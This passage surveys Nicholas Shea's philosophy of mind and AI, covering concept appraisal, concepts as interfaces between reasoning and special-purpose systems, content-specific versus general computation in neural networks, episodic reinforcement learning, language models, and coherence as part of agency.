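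These findings show that teaching can change metacognition, but they are weaker evidence about how metacognitive abilities first arise, because adults in a laboratory already have the abilities that the experimenters modify. Heyes and colleagues distinguished their main claim from the stronger claim that cultural selection has improved metacognition over generations as the more useful habits spread, and said that the stronger claim had less support. They also suggested a way to test it. If people pass on metacognitive skill, working with a partner who judges their own accuracy well should improve one's own judgement more than working with one who judges it badly.

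Shea has since co-authored *Asymmetric projection of introspection* (2025), a laboratory study of how people use knowledge of themselves to predict a partner. According to its abstract in the University of London's *Professor Nicholas Shea*, people estimate how well someone else will do partly from how well they would do themselves. This works for partners who are equally good or worse, but not for better ones, and people coordinated less well with partners more skilled than themselves. A particular pattern of activity at the front of the brain accompanied this projection. When the researchers altered activity in that area, the projection changed and coordination suffered, which suggests that the area helps produce the behaviour. The study supports part of the 2014 idea by linking self-assessment to coordination, but it also shows a case in which relying on self-assessment makes coordination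 worse.

### Do people monitor their concepts?

In *Concept-metacognition*, Shea asked whether people register that some concepts are more dependable than others. For example, a person who cracks open a hazelnut learns that hazelnuts rattle and how they taste. Storing this under HAZELNUT leads to good predictions, while storing it under PHYSICAL OBJECT would lead the person to expect the same of a brick, so HAZELNUT is the more dependable concept for this purpose. Scientists sometimes consider the dependability of a concept openly, as in the debate over whether to give up the concept of innateness. Shea suggested that people might also have a less reflective sense of dependability that affects which concepts they use without their having to think about it.

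In the first experiments, reported in *Feelings of Understanding and Dependability* (2019), Hampton, Thorne and colleagues had people rate 160 concepts on eight dimensions, such as how informative a concept is and how much the person knows about it. Two broad factors emerged, how well people felt they grasped a concept and how far they felt it belonged to deeper expert knowledge that supports predictions. The full paper, *Concept Appraisal* (2021), found that people rated several of these dimensions reliably, and that a single factor, how well people believe they understand a concept, accounted for four of them. The ratings also varied with how specific a concept is, as with ANIMAL, DOG and POODLE, and predicted which concepts people relied on when generalising from one case to others.

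This is good evidence that people can assess their concepts when asked and that these assessments relate to how they reason. It is less clear that the main factor measures dependability, since someone may feel they understand WITCH perfectly well but never rely on it to predict anything.

Five further studies, published in 2022, looked at where the ratings come from. The researchers taught people new categories, varying the spacing of the lessons or how easy the examples were to see. These changes affected how well people thought they had learnt a category and how confident they were when tested, as in earlier research, but had no reliable effect on their ratings of the concepts themselves. Telling people about the causes behind a category did affect some of the ratings. This counts against the idea that a feeling of ease produces the ratings, and suggests that they depend more on people's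 beliefs about the category. However, the studies used newly learnt concepts, so a feeling that builds up over years of use could still play a part.

Shea gave feelings a larger role in his account of reasoning, *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* (2024). Thinking of salt may make someone think of pepper, but that is not an inference. In an inference, the person has some sense that the conclusion follows. Shea argued that this sense is a feeling of reliability and does not require a further belief about the inference. The evidence is mostly indirect, since it comes from the role of such feelings in memory and other mental processes.

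### Concepts at the Interface

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) turned from how people judge concepts to what concepts do. He argued that they connect general-purpose reasoning with the special-purpose systems used in perception, movement and emotion. General-purpose reasoning can follow the same steps whatever its subject, as when a person concludes from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" that the match is off. It is flexible, but slow and demanding. Special-purpose systems are fast and hold a great deal of information, but each deals with a limited range of things. In Shea's account, a concept is a temporary label in working memory that can combine with other labels to form a thought and gives access to information about its subject stored in many different systems.

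This is useful in planning. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy a second-hand piano for a flat at the top of a narrow staircase. They have never seen a piano on those stairs, so they have no memory of it to draw on. Thinking of the piano on the stairs combines two concepts, and each brings in information from elsewhere, such as the shape of a piano, how heavy it would feel to lift, and the tight turn at the landing. The person can then imagine carrying the piano up and find that it gets stuck at the turn. That result returns to deliberate thought as a new belief, and they can reason from it that they would need a crane or a smaller piano. It would have been harder to reach this conclusion by reasoning or imagery alone.

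The example depends on being able to combine concepts freely. In an online symposium on the Brains Blog, Johan Heemskerk and Gualtiero Piccinini suggested that combining a subject with a predicate, as in "the orange is round", is a form of structural representation, like the rat's map of places. Shea disagreed in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. He argued that the links in the rat's map can represent only closeness between places, whereas joining ORANGE to ROUND does not commit the thinker to any particular relation between things in the world, which is why the same way of combining concepts works for so many subjects. In the same symposium, Eric Margolis asked for a clearer account of what language contributes. Shea agreed that this was missing and said he had tried to keep the theory neutral because the evidence had not settled the matter.

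In a review, Edouard Machery (2026) praised the book as a major contribution but found the idea of a label puzzling. Thinking about cats can bring up poetry as well as images of cats. If the concept CAT is a label for everything it can call to mind, it is a label for almost anything. If it is a label only for information about cats, Shea needs to explain what makes a motor skill, for example, be about cats.

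Machery also saw a conflict between two of Shea's claims. Shea holds that two uses of CAT count as the same concept because they connect to the same lasting body of information, but also that formal reasoning depends on the form of the labels, not on what they connect to. Shea suggested in response that labels for the same concept share a form within one episode of reasoning, though not necessarily from one episode to the next. Machery asked why they should not share it across episodes too. Shea's suggestion is still tenable, because formal reasoning only needs labels to keep the same form within an episode, even if they could keep it for longer. In algebra, *x* has to stand for the same thing throughout one calculation, but tomorrow's calculation can use *y* instead. This does not answer the question about cats and poetry.

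### The frame problem and the if-then problem

Almost anything a person knows could turn out to matter to a decision. Nobody can check all of it, yet people often think of the right things quickly. How they do so is one version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Shea's answer begins with the special-purpose systems. Through long experience, these build up many assumptions about what matters to what, and they apply them all at once, without a search. Shea compares this to how a trained neural network works. Someone who imagines the piano on the stairs notices the tight turn without going through a list of facts about pianos. By using concepts to run several such systems on imagined situations, and adding rules of thumb, a thinker can "approximate an isotropic search for relevance", a search in which any piece of knowledge might count.

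Relying only on built-in responses leads to the opposite difficulty, which Shea calls the if-then problem. Such a system needs a response ready for each case, and the cases multiply when one condition changes the significance of another. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are more than a million combinations. Deliberate reasoning does not have to prepare for them all, because it can put together separate pieces of knowledge when a new combination comes up. On Shea's view, each kind of thinking makes up for the main weakness of the other, and concepts allow them to work together.

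Machery doubted that this solves the frame problem. If each concept connects to a limited body of information, a thinker using it will miss relevant facts stored elsewhere. If it connects to nearly everything, calling it a label explains little. And the thinker still has to imagine the right situation, which looks like the frame problem again. The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because people often miss relevant facts and Shea claims only an approximate search. The last is harder to answer. Shea can explain why someone who has thought of the piano on the stairs then thinks of the tight turn, but he has said less about why they thought of the stairs rather than the neighbours or the price of tuning.

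## Artificial neural networks and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

In a 2007 paper on neural networks, Shea asked which things inside a trained network carry content. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, a chapter in the 2016 collection *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, he asked how a network acquires new contents. He later wrote about how networks process their representations and what would make an AI system an agent.

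### How a network acquires new representations

The chapter answers an argument by Jerry Fodor that people cannot learn a truly new concept. Fodor took learning to be a matter of forming a hypothesis and testing it against experience. But someone who tests the hypothesis that a thing is a carburettor must already be able to think about carburettors. They could get round this by building the concept out of simpler ones, but Fodor thought that few words have definitions that would allow it. He concluded that most concepts at the level of single words, even CARBURETTOR, are innate. (He softened this view in later work.)

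Other philosophers had replied that some learning is not hypothesis testing. For instance, a person can pick out an object's obvious features and link them to a new mental symbol. Shea agreed, but thought that Fodor's argument rested on the deeper assumption that psychology can explain a new representation only as a step that makes sense given the contents of earlier ones, as a conclusion does given its premises.

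Neural networks seemed to provide a counterexample, but Fodor had an argument against them too. Connectionists said that a network's representations are distributed. Fodor replied that if they are distributed over neurons, the claim is only about how brains implement a psychological theory, and if they are distributed over other representations, it is the old idea of building complex concepts out of simple ones. Shea answered that representations can be distributed over units that represent nothing on their own. In a colour-classifying network that Laakso and Cottrell described in 2000, the input for each sample consisted of 12 readings of reflected light. Each reading was an eight-digit binary number, so the network had 96 input units, each holding one digit. A single unit may correlate with something in the world, but that is not enough to give it content.

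NETtalk, which assigns speech sounds to text, illustrates how training changes a network. At first its weights are arbitrary, and its hidden layer has no clusters that could represent anything. By the end of training, the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants. The explanation is statistical, since the learning procedure works on correlations between unit activity and features of the samples. The input layer represents strings of letters throughout training, but the network does not infer "vowel" from those strings, and nobody has defined "vowel" in terms of them.

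The network did not reach the new contents, the broader classes of vowel and consonant, by reasoning from old ones. A critic could object that contents are part of the explanation, because the error signal used in training depends on the designers treating the output units as speech sounds. But those contents concern only individual sounds.

Shea found a similar pattern in babies. Half an hour after birth, they tend to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This unlearnt bias gives a second system many faces to learn from, and that system learns to recognise a particular person, such as John. The bias helps cause the later ability, but its content does not serve as a premise for it. The process still counts as learning, unlike gaining the ability from a chance bump on the head, because it extracts information about John from experience.

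These examples are enough to refute a claim about all representations. They are weaker evidence about concepts, Fodor's subject, because a cluster for vowels, unlike a concept, does not combine freely with others to form thoughts. Shea moves between concepts and simpler representations because Fodor's argument, if it worked, would apply to both. This is fair as a reply to Fodor, but it leaves open how much human concept learning happens this way.

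### Content-specific and non-content-specific computation

Shea (2021, in print 2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, turned to what systems do with the representations they have. He distinguishes two kinds of computation by what makes a processing step "faithful" to content, meaning that true inputs lead to outputs that are true, or at least likely to be. In a content-specific computation, the step is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output, whereas in a non-content-specific computation it is faithful whatever the contents are.

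An image classifier mostly performs the first kind. In training, it learns to respond to one range of patterns with "train" and to another with "cherry". Both responses are usually right, but only because the first patterns tend to come from pictures of trains and the second from pictures of cherries. One can infer almost nothing about how the network should respond to cherries from how it should respond to trains.

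Logical inference is different. From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", one can conclude that Socrates is mortal. Anyone who can draw this inference can conclude in the same way, from "all meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat", that Oleg is skittish, even if they have never thought about meerkats.

Shea argued that the distinction applies at the level where representations are found, which in these networks is the level of whole patterns of activity. A step is therefore not of the general kind just because the network multiplies activity by weights and adds up the results, as it does at every step. Similarly, image classifiers often apply the same weights to every part of a picture, but those weights may treat one arrangement of edges quite differently from another. Studies of one such classifier suggested that its layers turned edges into shapes and textures, and these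 into parts of objects. These steps look more like a large collection of assumptions such as "dogs bark" than like a rule of logic.

The distinction also differs from having variables, such as *x* in algebra. The inference about Oleg is general, although each of its terms already has a definite content. The distinction differs from compositionality too, which means building representations out of reusable parts. A system could build "Fido is a dog" out of parts and still have a special disposition to go straight from that thought to "Fido barks". Shea argued that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation, an idea he developed in *Concepts at the Interface*.

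### Deep episodic reinforcement learning

Shea's main example of a machine that combines the two kinds is deep episodic reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. An ordinary deep network does this by adjusting its weights a little after each experience. The episodic version also keeps a record of individual experiences. When it plays a video game, it stores a code for each screen, the action it takes, and the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less.

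When the system meets a new screen, it looks up the most similar stored screens and estimates the value of each possible action from what happened before. If *Rᵢ* is the reward recorded after an action on an earlier screen, and *wᵢ* is that screen's similarity to the present one, the estimate is the weighted average

*V* = Σ*wᵢRᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

Suppose the system has seen three similar screens and jumped each time, winning twice (a reward of 1) and losing once (a reward of 0). If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3 for the wins and 0.2 for the loss, the estimated value of jumping is 0.8. The system estimates the value of its other options the same way and can then choose the action with the highest estimate.

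The calculation works the same way whatever the screens show, so it is non-content-specific. But it needs a useful measure of similarity, and two screens can differ in thousands of pixels without differing in anything that matters to the game. A deep network therefore converts the pixels into a more compact code, which training gradually improves. That conversion is content-specific, because it depends on what matters in this game.

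The trained network and the episodic store each have weaknesses that the other can reduce. The network responds quickly, but it needs a great deal of data, and learning something new can destroy what it learnt before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding an entry to the episodic store overwrites nothing, and a single experience can improve the very next decision. However, as the store grows, the system has more entries to search, so decisions take more computation. Retrieving only the relevant memories, as the human hippocampus seems to do, would reduce that computation.

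Explicit memory has a further advantage when the right action depends on the distant past. In Shea's example, an animal should turn left at a lone pine because it saw nearly ripe fruit elsewhere some days ago. A system that relied only on trained dispositions would need a separate disposition for every sequence of past events that might matter. Ten earlier observations with two possible results each give 1,024 sequences. A system with explicit memory records what it saw and can use the information when it becomes relevant.

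The cognitive scientists Charles Gallistel and Adam King had argued from this kind of difficulty that a useful computer has to keep its memory separate from its processor. Shea thought that they underestimated what trained dispositions could do. Researchers had trained networks on many related reward problems until the networks could adapt to a new one without changing their weights, through changes in their activity alone. But he expected this approach to require too many resources as the sequences got longer.

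### Language models after 2021

Shea's account of AI dates from 2021, when his example of an advanced language model was GPT-3. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Shea treated this as a further success for trained dispositions, with the examples and the question forming one long input. He also cited evidence that some components of such models perform more general operations, such as identifying the object of a sentence or tracking which words refer to the same thing. He therefore regarded it as an empirical question which steps in a network are content-specific. His remark that AI was still a long way from flexible planning with reusable elements is now out of date.

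Networks have also improved at what philosophers call systematicity, an ability that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued they lacked. For example, anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". According to *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that networks can meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if their training uses earlier learning episodes to improve later learning. On Shea's distinction, the networks could be applying a general procedure, or they could have learnt enough special-purpose steps to cover the cases in the test, and the result does not show which.

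The same uncertainty arises when a language model correctly concludes that Oleg is skittish. A better test would use premises that conflict with what the model has learnt, such as "no sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow". A content-specific step from "sparrow" to "flies" would then tend to produce the wrong answer, while a general rule would not. Success would still be indirect evidence, so researchers would also need to examine the model's internal processing.

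*The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers attribute the models' performance to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. Shea's distinction suggests that this choice is too simple. A content-specific process need not be shallow, since it can pass through many layers and pick up on subtle features, and one model can use both kinds of computation.

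Several papers in a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on representation in neuroscience and AI discuss whether a language model's internal states are about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states have content of their own, not just content that people give them by interpreting the output. The issue's editors, Sprevak and Fallon, report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a model doesn't need a body or senses for this.

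Shea's theory could support the first part of this conclusion, since training can stabilise what a model does and so give it task functions. But the theory makes it harder to settle what the contents are about. If training rewards only the correct prediction of the next word, a state's correlation with patterns in text explains the model's success directly, while its correlation with the weather, for example, explains that success only through what people write about the weather. By Shea's rule, such a state would represent something about text. The case that it represents the weather would be stronger if training also rewarded answers for being true.

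In the same issue, Fintan Mallory argues against identifying the vehicles of content in a language model with any single kind of component, whether neurons, patterns of activity or regions of activation space. On this view, Shea's clusters would be one kind of vehicle among several. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster go further, arguing that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, including in how it treats error. If they are right, a theory designed for brains may not capture what AI researchers mean by "representation", although it could still be true of the machines those researchers build.

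### What makes an AI system an agent

Shea's summary of his own paper in the issue, *Representation and Agency*, is dated 3 April 2026 and begins with two views of what it is to represent a goal. For an instrumentalist, a system represents a goal if it behaves in a certain pattern. Many instrumentalists follow Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. For a realist, representing a goal requires a real internal state. In Shea's terms, accounts of agency based only on behaviour describe "outcome-directedness", and accounts that require internal representations describe "goal-directedness".

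Instrumentalists can attribute a goal to a system only where its behaviour makes sense as a whole, so anything they count as an agent is already fairly coherent. If a robot carries boxes to a shelf, takes them down again, and repeats this all day, an observer has little reason to say that it wants the boxes on the shelf.

Realists have no such guarantee, because they can assign content to each internal state separately. One of the robot's states might represent boxes on the shelf as a goal, and another might represent boxes on the floor. Each could guide the robot's movements efficiently while it was in control, but the robot would still get nothing done.

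Shea gives the human example of a buffet. He wants to eat, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. To act on both goals, he has to weigh them against each other in a fairly stable way. If he put his reputation first one moment and the food first the next, each choice would undermine the other. Calculating the best way to reach whichever goal mattered most at the time would not solve this.

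Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency should include mechanisms for coherence, which keep a system's goals from undermining one another. He treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including coherence. More sophisticated systems need more coherence because they have more goals and more ways of pursuing them, and so more opportunities to work against themselves. Engineers who want to build agents will therefore have to design or train them for coherence. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung lists the dimensions of agency as goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Some of these may require coherence in practice, but Dung does not make it a separate dimension.

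It is less clear that incoherence makes something less of an agent, rather than just worse at getting what it wants. Shea says that substantial incoherence is normal in people, who are the standard example of agents. His best answer is that a system with no stable way of trading off its goals is less able to achieve any of them. That makes some coherence necessary, but it does not establish how much.

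A reader who commented on the summary raised a different problem. Instrumentalists used to argue that representations cannot have their contents one at a time. The reader wrote that a realist may reject this argument but must then explain how separate representations come to form a coherent system. Shea gives part of an explanation in the summary, where he says that more sophisticated mechanisms for pursuing goals also promote coherence to some degree. His wider theory also suggests that learning and natural selection would favour coherence, because they tend to preserve systems that succeed, and a system that constantly undoes its own work will rarely succeed. This explains why coherence would be useful but not which mechanism produces it, so the realist still has most of the explanation to supply.

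Sprevak and Fallon draw a stronger conclusion from the paper, suggesting that realists should perhaps assign an agent's representations as a group rather than one by one. Shea's summary does not require this, because one could settle the content of each state separately and then ask whether the system is coherent enough to be an agent.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states, and concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, coherence will be hard to measure too, because an observer has to know a system's goals to tell whether it is undermining them. The robot with the boxes, for example, might be wasting its time or testing the shelf. A realist can reply that a goal may exist even if it is hard to detect, but engineers would still need some way to check that their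 mechanisms work.

### Consciousness and belief in unfamiliar systems

Shea has also written about how to judge whether an unfamiliar system is conscious. People usually rely on signs such as what someone says and whether they can control their behaviour, but these signs are hard to apply to infants, people with brain damage, other animals and AI systems. In a 2020 paper, Tim Bayne and Shea defended treating consciousness as a natural kind, like gold. People first identified gold by its colour and weight, then discovered the atomic structure that explains these properties and could use it to test doubtful samples. Similarly, researchers could start with clear cases of consciousness, look for other features that regularly occur with it, and use any common underlying cause to develop better tests.

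The strategy may be difficult to apply to AI even if it is sound. The clear cases are all human, and a machine might have only some of the features that occur together in people. Researchers would then have to decide which features matter.

An earlier paper has a similar implication for beliefs. It argues that Martians with a very different mental organisation could have psychological states without beliefs or desires, because beliefs and desires depend on the particular ways they interact in humans. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have representations, and perhaps something like a mind, without beliefs in the human sense.

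Shea's published work on AI is about what AI systems are and how they work, not policy. None of his papers up to 2023 in SAS-Space's *Browse by Author* has a title about AI policy. When the British Academy elected him a Fellow in 2026, its summary of his work listed artificial intelligence alongside the philosophy of mind, cognitive science and biology.
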